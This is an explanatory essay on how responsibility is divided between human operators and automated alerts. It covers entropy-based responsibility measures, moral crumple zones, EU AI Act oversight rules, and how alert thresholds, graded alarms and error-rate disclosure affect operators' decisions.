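In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and both heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be true, given how many warnings are false. Obeying a warning can also cause harm. A doctor with no way to check a sepsis alert may treat a patient because of it, and harm the patient if the alert is wrong.

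### Duty, cause, liability and blame

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. Suppose a pilot obeys a false collision alarm and the sudden climb injures a passenger.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | The pilot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The duties that come with someone's job | The pilot had a duty to fly the manoeuvre |
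| Causal | How much someone's own contribution shaped the outcome | Small, because any pilot who followed procedure would have done the same |
| Legal | Who must pay compensation or face punishment | Possibly the airline or the maker of faulty equipment |
| Moral | Who deserves blame | Probably not the pilot |

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe two ways operators' duties can exceed their influence. An employer may hold an operator accountable for a result without giving them the authority to change it. Or an operator may have full authority to overrule the machine, but so little information of their own that using that authority would hardly change the results.

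The law often treats causation as all or nothing. As Douer and Meyer explain, a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused caused the harm. In a civil claim, the claimant usually has to show only that the defendant probably caused it, and then receives full damages. If the probability drops from 51% to 49%, the claimant receives nothing. Under a doctrine called comparative responsibility, courts can instead divide the damages according to what each party contributed, but they then need a way to measure those contributions.

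### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer propose a measure for people who work with automated systems. Let X be the operator's action and Y the alert's message. The measure is based on entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If an operator acts in half of all cases, the entropy of the action is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the operator acts in 90% of cases, it is 0.47 bits, because an observer could usually guess the action. If the operator always acts, it is zero. The operator's share is

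share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once an observer knows the alert's message, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the message and the action together. (The paper on their experiments misprints the last term as H(X).) So the share is the part of the uncertainty about the action that the alert does not explain.

Suppose an alarm sounds in 50 of 100 cases, and the operator usually follows the alert.

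| | Operator acts | Operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 10 |
| Silence | 10 | 40 |

H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, because alarms and actions each occur in half of the cases. The four combinations of alarm and action have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so H(X,Y) is 1.72 bits. Subtracting H(Y) gives an H(X|Y) of 0.72 bits, and the operator's share is 72%. If the operator followed the alert in 90% of cases instead of 80%, the share would be 47%, and at 98% it would be 14%. If the operator always followed the alert, only two combinations would occur, each half of the time, so H(X,Y) would equal H(Y) and the share would be zero.

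Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon operator whose share of responsibility is close to zero. The operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. The weapon cannot fire without the operator, so the arrangement meets a formal requirement for human control, but the operator adds no information.

Douer and Meyer also describe an older measure that gives the opposite result. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action decides the outcome. In a 5–0 vote, two other people would have to switch sides before one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/3. The weapon operator's action is already decisive, so N is zero and the responsibility is the maximum of 1. Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to one known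 event, whereas a designer needs an average over many future ones. But it shows that "causal responsibility" can mean either being necessary for an outcome or adding something that the machine did not.

The entropy measure also doesn't distinguish good judgement from noise. If alarms sound in half of all cases and an operator acts on a random half of those alarms, the operator's share of responsibility is 62%, even though the operator knows only whether the alarm sounded.

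### How much students contributed, and how responsible they felt

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv. Each student judged whether a rectangle came from a group of longer or shorter rectangles, which represented faulty and sound products. Faulty products made up 40% of the total. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound product, and lost two for accepting a faulty product.

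The researchers controlled the difficulty by changing how much the lengths of the two groups overlapped, which gave half of the students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with a weak alert and 100 with a strong one, using the first 50 of each for practice. The best share in the table is that of a perfectly rational person who knows how good the alert is.

| Students' d′ | Alert's d′ | Best share | Actual share | Best joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
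|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with poor information and a strong alert should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%. Together with the alert they reached a d′ of 2.0, while the alert alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by obeying it every time. That would have reduced their share to zero. A larger human share is therefore not always desirable, at least if the aim is to make fewer mistakes.

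In a second experiment, 30 other students with a d′ of 1 used two alerts, both with a d′ of 2.3. One alert had the same threshold as before, and the other had a very low one. The low-threshold alert caught 99.6% of faulty products but also gave an alarm for 65% of sound ones, so only 51% of its alarms were true. With the lower threshold, the best share rose from 12% to 73%, and the actual share from 43% to 85%. A designer who lowers the threshold to avoid misses can leave much more of the decision to the operator, even though the alert is just as sensitive.

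Across the six conditions in both experiments, the correlation between the best and actual shares was 0.98, so the measure predicted well which conditions would have larger shares, but not how large each share would be. In both experiments, students with poor information contributed almost four times as much as they should have with the strong alert and the ordinary threshold.

The researchers also asked students how much they had used each alert and whether they could have done as well without it. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for how responsible the students felt.

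| Students' d′ | With the weak alert | With the strong alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The scores followed the same pattern as the actual shares, but in a statistical analysis they depended more on how good the students thought the alert was than on how much the students had contributed.

These questions were about contribution, not duty or blame. The students also rated how far they agreed that a person who uses the alert remains responsible for the classification. Agreement averaged 5.9 with the weak alert. With the strong alert, it averaged 4.3 among students with poor information and 5.0 among the others, both above the midpoint of 4. People may therefore hold someone responsible for work to which they think that person contributes little. The evidence is limited because the questions differed in more than one way and the students' mistakes harmed nobody.

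### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions cannot show whether one particular decision was reasonable, so Douer and Meyer propose two further measures in their 2023 paper and apply them to an example. In the example, one case in five is dangerous, and the alert distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones better (d′ = 2) than the operator does (d′ = 1.5). An alarm sounds, but the operator's own evidence strongly suggests that all is well. The operator ignores the alarm, and the danger turns out to be real.

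The chance of danger is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any evidence, the odds of danger are 1 to 4, or 0.25. An alarm is about 10.2 times as likely in danger as in normal conditions, but the operator's evidence is about 29.2 times as likely in normal conditions as in danger.

| Evidence used | Odds of danger | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 0.25 × 10.2 = 2.55 | 72% |
| Operator's evidence alone | 0.25 / 29.2 = 0.009 | 1% |
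| Both | 0.25 × 10.2 / 29.2 = 0.087 | 8% |

A correct decision is worth 10 points, a needless response −10 and a miss −20. The average results are

responding: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

ignoring: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

Ignoring the alarm was clearly the better choice, although it ends badly in 8% of such cases. In those cases, an investigator who knew only the outcome would see that the operator had dismissed a true alarm.

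The first measure gives the operator's share of the information behind the decision. It compares the final estimate of 8% with the estimates from the alarm alone and the operator alone, on a scale from 0 for identical estimates to 1 for completely different ones. The final estimate is at a distance of 0.585 from the alarm's estimate and 0.158 from the operator's, so the operator's share is 0.585 / (0.585 + 0.158), or 79%. A court should not treat this as 79% of the fault, because the operator supplied most of the information and still made a reasonable decision.

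The second measure scores how reasonable the action was. The best action scores 1, and any other action scores e raised to the power of its average result minus the best action's. Responding to the alarm would have scored e^−16, practically zero. But the score depends on the units. Dividing all the points by ten doesn't change the decision, but it raises the score for responding to e^−1.6, about 0.2. The measure ranks the actions correctly, but scores between 0 and 1 mean little unless everyone agrees on the units.

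Now suppose the alarm is the operator's only evidence. The chance of danger is 72%, so responding is worth 4.4 points on average and ignoring the alarm is worth −11.6. The operator should respond, even though 28% of such responses will be needless. If a needless response causes harm, both measures count against blaming the operator, because the operator's share of the information was zero and the decision was reasonable.

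### When a low share is not an excuse

These measures use only the information the operator had and do not account for whether the operator should have looked for more. An operator with no instruments and one who sat beside a working gauge without looking at it would both have a zero share of the responsibility.

An operator's causal share can be low because the operator neglected a duty to check. In the example, 28% of responses to the alarm alone are needless, and each is 20 points worse than doing nothing. Responding without checking loses an average of 5.6 points compared with knowing the truth. If checking the gauge would have revealed the truth and lost fewer points than that, the operator should have checked it. Where checking is too slow, as with an instruction from TCAS, the pilot's duty is to obey.

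The calculations also assume that the probabilities are known and constant. Learning and fatigue change how operators behave, and the base rate can differ between workplaces. In the example, responding to the alarm alone is best only if more than about 6% of cases are dangerous. Of the four US health systems that tested Epic's newer sepsis model, only the one in Oregon had a sepsis rate above that threshold. Acting on an alarm alone could therefore be reasonable in one hospital and unreasonable in another, even with the same alert and the same stakes.

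The stakes matter just as much. Ignoring the alarm in the original example would have been the wrong choice if the penalty for a miss had been more than about 220 points instead of 20. Two experts who agree on everything that happened could still judge the operator differently because they disagree about how bad a miss is.

Investigators may also be unable to establish what evidence the operator had. After the 2025 Washington collision, they could only infer which aircraft the helicopter's instructor pilot had seen. Douer and Meyer recommend testing how much the results change under different assumptions. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the first model to operators, describes the work as a proof of concept and an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real life.

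Finally, the measures divide contributions only between the operator and the machine. If the operator's share is 12%, the machine's 88% reflects choices by people not included in the calculation, such as the engineer who set the threshold and the manager who bought the system.

### Operators who absorb the blame

These missing people are central to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

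One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. The operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, because they thought there was too much cooling water. No instrument showed the level directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money. But within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described wider failures but also said the accident would have been minor without human mistakes.

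Discussing Air France 447, Elish notes that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They don't certify how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. So if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

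Douer and Meyer's approach could lead to a different view of that crew. Comparing the stall warning with the pilot's actions would assign him a large share of the responsibility, because he did not follow the warning. That comparison would leave out his training and the cockpit's design, which Elish considers essential to explaining what he did.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known overdoses. The display indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Journalists blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when they could see that something was wrong and when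 journalists report the accident before investigators have explained it.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and did not count how often press reports or investigations blame operators, so the article cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. The article is also about public perceptions of blame and does not analyse legal liability. Elish argues the two are connected, because people who believe an accident was their fault may not use their legal rights.

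The case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is harder to judge. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the carmaker's automatic braking. But the safety driver's main duty was to watch the road, and police said she had probably been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her duty, but the company had relied on her to stay alert during long periods with almost nothing to do.

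### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on organisations that make or use AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer cannot meet this duty by telling an untrained employee to approve every alert.

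These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed both articles without otherwise changing them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The type of alert determines whether the duties will apply and, if so, when.

| Alert | Oversight duties under the Act |
|---|---|
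| Tank alarm with a fixed limit | Usually none, because a fixed rule written by people does not count as AI |
| AI safety alert in the gas, water or electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI sepsis alert that counts as a high-risk medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety alert in factory machinery | Through machinery law, which must include similar requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety alert in an aircraft or a car | Not directly, but regulators must take the requirements into account in new rules for the sector |

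The European Commission can also limit the makers' duties for medical devices and some other products if existing law already protects people equally well. Makers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as they do not significantly change its design. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff who work with AI. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

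The power to override an alert does not by itself improve decisions. The students with poor information had that power and did worse than the alert would have done alone. But oversight can also mean watching how a system performs over time. An operator who follows every alert, and so has a share of zero in each decision, may still notice that false alarms have doubled and get the system switched off. The entropy measure would not count this contribution, because it assumes that the system's performance stays the same.

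The EU AI Act usually forbids anyone from acting on a match from a high-risk system for identifying people at a distance until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The two confirmations are less independent if both people compare the same poor photographs.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer argue that an organisation could formally satisfy this rule by adding an employee who approves the computer's recommendations but contributes almost nothing. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a 2023 case about credit scores, ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly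 on it.

These oversight rules don't settle who must compensate a person injured because of a wrong alert. Under EU product liability law, the maker of a defective device that helped cause the injury owes the victim full compensation, even if an operator's mistake also contributed. The maker may then be able to recover part of the money from the operator's employer under national law.

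## What designers can change

Before any operator hears an alert, an engineer or a buyer can move its threshold, grade its alarms, make the underlying data quicker to access, or disclose how often and why it goes off. They can also remove the operator or the alert from the decision.

### Moving the threshold

The formula for the best threshold follows from asking what happens if a designer lowers the threshold very slightly. A few cases that used to score just below it now set off an alarm. Each normal case among them adds a false alarm, at a cost of F, and each dangerous one avoids a miss, which saves M. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

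p × g₁ × M > (1 − p) × g₀ × F

where p is the base rate, and g₁ and g₀ are how common that score is among dangerous and normal cases. At the best threshold the two sides are equal, so g₁ / g₀ = [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M), which is β*. In other words, the system should give an alarm whenever the chance of danger exceeds F / (F + M).

This derivation assumes that someone acts on every alarm. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out what changes if people stop responding. They study weather warnings, but illustrate the problem with Aesop's shepherd boy. Running to help costs the villagers $60 in lost work, whether or not there is a wolf, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. If the villagers always come, the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%.

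Now suppose that the villagers answer fewer warnings when more of them are false. In the simplest version of the model, they answer 10% of warnings if the threshold is 10%, 50% if it is 50%, and so on. If every chance of a wolf from 0 to 100% is equally common, the average loss is

loss / L = 1/2 + qc(1 − t) − q(1 − t²) / 2

where L is the value of the sheep, c is the cost of responding divided by L, t is the threshold and q is the share of warnings that the villagers answer. The first term is the loss if nobody ever responds, the second is the cost of responding, and the third is the loss that responding prevents. With q equal to t, the best threshold for the villagers is 59%. Even if responding cost almost nothing, it would be 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather.

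The table applies the formula to the villagers, who would lose an average of $300 with no warnings at all.

| Threshold | Average loss if villagers answer every warning | Average loss if they answer fewer when more are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $57 | $276 |
| 59% | $128 | $199 |

Raising the threshold helps only if people ignore warnings. Persuading the villagers to respond to every warning at the 10% threshold would save far more than raising it. Airlines similarly require pilots to follow every TCAS resolution advisory.

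The exact figures depend on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. Raising the threshold also helps less, reducing losses by less than 5%, when people are so intolerant of false alarms that they respond only to near-certain warnings, which the system can seldom give.

The best threshold can also differ between operators. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, point out that a designer could argue for giving novice drivers more collision warnings, because they overlook dangers, or fewer, because they may brake too hard at a false warning. Only a test can show which effect is larger. In their experiment, 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker. A lower threshold reduced the more able participants' errors on the easier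 texts by 30%, but the best threshold changed with both ability and text difficulty.

Letting operators choose the threshold does not solve this problem. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold with which they made fewer errors. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which people moved a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Operators may not want the choice either. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight clinicians used a program that marks arousals in sleep recordings. Four wanted a higher threshold, but six opposed a slider for adjusting it. The study suggests offering two or three tested settings instead.

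Designers who cannot estimate the costs sometimes set a limit on false alarms, but a limit in percent can be misleading. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. When false alarms were limited to 1% of time windows, the system gave 58 per hour of hazard-free driving. That rate is uncertain because it comes from six alarms in about six minutes of recordings, but a driver would hardly tolerate even a tenth of it.

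The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the window used to measure it. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), an alarm that predicted when drivers would take over from an automated system had a false alarm rate of 5.3% per short interval but 10.0% per longer window. Designers should therefore convert the limit on false alarms into a number per hour or per shift before they choose a threshold.

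### Grading the alert

A graded alert uses more than one threshold, for example one for a yellow warning and a higher one for a red alarm, so it keeps some of the information that a binary alert discards. This works only if higher scores mean that danger is more likely. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tested alerts on past patient data, and the share of true alerts rose from 25% for weaker alerts to 66% for stronger ones.

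In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a binary and a three-level alert in the simulated chemical plant, with 60 participants. Both alerts flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers. Participants who could not check the alerts answered about two-thirds of the binary alarms. With the three-level alert, they answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, made fewer wrong decisions and completed more chemical orders. The cry-wolf effect was now limited to the yellow warnings, most of which were false.

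In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a four-level alert and tested 44 students, who could not check the alerts.

| Alert | Signal | Times per 100 containers | PPV | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
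| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The remaining level in each alert is a green light. Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-level alert and the most with the binary alert. The graded alerts reduced needless responses but not misses, the more dangerous mistake.

Students given four alert levels used them almost as if there were two. They responded to nearly all red and most amber signals, and treated yellow like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a binary alert with a stricter threshold, between yellow and amber, might work just as well.

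The same three researchers tested this idea in an experiment published in 2020, with results from 59 students. The strict binary alert sounded half as often as the ordinary one, and 69% of its alarms were true. Students who used it missed fewer faults than any other group, although it missed more faults than any other alert. They evidently answered every alarm, while students with the ordinary binary alert ignored many. The four-level alert led to a better joint d′ than the ordinary binary alert, but a worse one than the strict alert. The three-level alert was not significantly better than the ordinary one.

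The gain in these experiments therefore seems to come mainly from the threshold, and extra levels help when they lead people to apply a stricter threshold. Both kinds of mistake had the same penalty, so the best policy was to respond only to signals that were true at least half the time. This policy leads to about 18 mistakes per 100 containers with the strict alert and with both graded alerts, so the extra levels could at best match the strict alert. They also gave students more ways to depart from the best policy.

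The ranking could change if a miss were 20 times as bad as a needless response. The strict alert leads to about 11 needless responses and 7 misses per 100 containers, which would be as bad as 151 needless responses. If operators answered every alarm, the ordinary alert would lead to 39 needless responses and one miss, equivalent to 59 needless responses. If they answered 38 of the 68 alarms, as the students did, the total would be equivalent to about 300. As with the villagers, a strict threshold is the better choice only if operators would leave some alarms from a more cautious one unanswered. People might answer more alarms when a miss is so serious, but these experiments did not test that.

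Alert levels can be more useful when each calls for a different action. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, some participants could check the containers. Of these, the group with the binary alert checked 92% of its alarms. The group with the graded alert checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and obeyed the other red alarms without checking. Both groups made about equally few wrong decisions, but the group with the graded alert had more time for other work.

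Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that graded alerts no longer had any advantage over binary ones when checking became more demanding. Changing the mix of warnings and alarms made no difference.

Graded alerts can even make performance worse. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked graduate students to find forbidden items in images of baggage. The analysis covered 18 students, six for each of three detectors that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The most accurate detector had a d′ of 2.56 on its own. With its binary alerts, students did about 11% better than the detector alone, but with its four-level alerts their d′ was only 1.87, even though they knew how reliable it was. Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused the students when simply following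 the advice would have worked well.

Zhou recommends graded alerts for less accurate detectors, but graded and binary alerts did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% accuracy. Each group had six people, so even the large difference at 90% needs to be replicated.

### Making the raw data quick to reach

A display that puts the relevant readings next to the alarm lowers K, the time and effort a check takes, so checking is worthwhile over a wider range of PPVs. Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, checking greatly reduced wrong decisions with both types of alert, but participants with the binary alert completed fewer orders.

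Operators check too much when the checks disrupt their work more than the mistakes they prevent would. Suppose that an alarm has a PPV of 95%, and that a check is a tenth as disruptive as a needless response. Checking 100 alarms is then as disruptive as ten needless responses but prevents only five, so an operator should obey such an alarm without checking it. If the PPV were 50%, the same checks would prevent 50 needless responses and be well worth making.

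Making a check quicker can also increase the total time operators spend checking, because they may check more often. Someone who gets 60 alarms an hour and checks 24 of them for 15 seconds each spends six minutes checking. If a new display shortens the check to eight seconds and the operator now checks every alarm, the total rises to eight minutes. Whether this is too much depends on how many mistakes the extra checks prevent and what other work has to wait. Designers can limit the problem by specifying which alarms operators should check and which they should obey at once.

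The data operators use to check an alert matter as much as how quickly they can check it. For a heart-rhythm alarm, a second view from the same electrodes may repeat the error that set off the alarm. The patient's pulse is better evidence because a loose electrode does not affect it.

### Disclosing error rates and reasons

In two experiments on setting thresholds, Botzer and colleagues tested whether people benefit more from knowing an alert's hit and false alarm rates or its PPV and NPV. In the first, 72 students decided whether to discard products using only an alert whose threshold they could adjust. All of them knew how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of mistake. Those who also saw the PPV and NPV came closest to the best threshold but did not reach it. A hospital or plant that discloses these values has to calculate them for its own base rate.

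Telling operators an alert's positive predictive value (PPV) can raise or lower their compliance. Botzer and colleagues cite Papastavrou and Lehto (1996), who argued that people who know the PPV will comply more because they will not take frequent false alarms as a sign that the system is broken. They also cite Bliss (2003), who found that people who know the PPV are less likely to answer every alarm. Either change could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on the stakes.

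Knowing that an alert makes errors doesn't always protect people from them. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport screeners with a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious areas of an X-ray image. The screeners knew its hit rate (75%) and false alarm rate (7%). They also knew it might frame a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag, but not how often. They still missed more knives when the detector made this kind of error, probably because the frame drew their attention away from the rest of the image. Publishing an error rate cannot prevent that distraction.

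Explanations of individual alerts can make people agree with a system more without making them better at spotting its errors. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The system was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the system's verdict, another had a dashboard that showed which data had led to the verdict, and a third could question a language model about the same evidence. Participants made a decision before and after using the system.

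| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the right decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the system's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but only to slightly above the 70% that people would have reached by accepting every verdict. People given explanations also became much more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. With a less accurate system, the same tendency to agree could have made their decisions worse.

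Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard and trusted the two about equally, but those who used the chat were the least likely to resist a wrong verdict, so ratings of the explanations would not have revealed this problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers make uncertainty less noticeable. They propose, but did not test, interfaces that make people stop and examine the evidence.

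*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) points out that considering advice helps only if people can tell when the advice, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. If the person overrules the system in a random 20% of cases, together they are right 86% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7), so accepting every answer would be better. An explanation of an alert is therefore useful only if it leads people to reject a larger share of wrong alerts than of right ones. Designers can measure this only if their tests include wrong alerts.

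### Letting the machine act, or removing the alert

When the operator and the alert differ greatly in ability, the designer can leave the decision to the better one. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes choosing by expected value, using the base rate, the costs, and each candidate's rates of misses and false alarms. With hₘ and fₘ for the machine's hit and false alarm rates, and hₒ and fₒ for the operator's, the machine is the better choice if

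p × (hₘ − hₒ) × M > (1 − p) × (fₘ − fₒ) × F

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator detects 90% of dangerous cases and responds needlessly in 2% of normal ones, while the machine detects 99% and responds needlessly in 5%. Over 100,000 cases, relying on the machine instead of the operator prevents nine misses and adds about 3,000 needless responses. The machine is the better choice if a miss is more than about 333 times as bad as a needless response.

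Letting the machine act also saves the time a person takes to decide. But a false alarm can then do more harm, as when a car brakes for no reason, so F must be higher in the calculation than for an alert that only warns.

The formula relies on error rates from known kinds of cases, and a machine may be useless for other kinds. The airport detector, for example, looks only for explosives. Huegli and colleagues suggest either giving screeners clear instructions or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second search, so that no screener has to judge the alarm from the image. The second option lets the machine decide about explosives, but someone must still examine the bags without an alarm for guns and knives.

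Zhou included a version in which the detector hid the images it judged safe. Of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images, the least accurate detector would have hidden nine from the screener, and the most accurate would have hidden three. Students with the most accurate detector trusted this version most, but the experiment did not compare how well people detected items with it and with the other formats.

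The value of the operator's flexibility depends on how common unfamiliar dangers are. Suppose the machine finds 99% of familiar dangers and no others, while the operator finds 90% of familiar dangers and 80% of unfamiliar ones. The machine then finds more dangers overall if fewer than about 10% are unfamiliar. That share is hard to estimate because test data contain only cases someone has already thought of. The designers of the Airbus stall warning, for example, did not expect an airliner to fly below 60 knots. Operators who no longer do a task may also lose the skill to step in when the machine fails.

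Removing the alert makes sense if operators decide better without it, as Wiczorek and Meyer's students did when their alert was weak. It may also make sense when there are too many alerts to use. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of statistical alerts a day. When none of the alerts were interesting, the reviewers could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong, and they went back to inspecting the data by hand.

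Meyer and Kuchar argue that an alert should improve detection or have another benefit that designers can specify, and that designers should otherwise think carefully before adding it. Before removing an alert, designers should find out what operators use it for. If one condition keeps setting off the same alarm, a deadband or delay may be enough.

### Judging an alert before deployment

The following procedure uses an invented alert that warns of dangerous pump starts in a plant. The alert has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%.

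1. Estimate the base rate in the place where the alert will work. If the plant starts pumps 2,000 times a month and one start in 500 is dangerous, there are four dangerous starts a month.
2. Calculate the PPV and the number of alarms. Here there are about four true and 40 false alarms a month, so the PPV is about 9%. Operators who cannot check should answer every alarm if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a needless response. If they are unlikely to do so, consider a stricter threshold.
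3. Calculate the NPV and the number of misses. The NPV is 99.99%, which still means one miss about every five months. Find out what else would protect the plant in that case, and how anyone would notice if the alert stopped working.
4. Compare the time a check takes with the time before harm occurs. If a check takes five minutes and damage begins after ten, operators can check every alarm in under four hours a month. If damage begins after one minute, they need a rule to respond at once, or the machine has to act.
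5. List the sensors and data behind the alert and behind the operator's check. If the operator's gauge uses the same sensor as the alert, their agreement is weak evidence that the alarm is true.
6. Measure joint performance. Ask the people who will use the alert to judge the same kinds of cases with and without it, and compare both results with the alert alone. Include wrong alerts, unfamiliar dangers and the operators' other work. Such a test needs more dangerous cases than the plant would normally have, so operators may trust the alarms more than they will in service. Repeat the measurement after some months of use, when they have heard the false alarms at their real rate.
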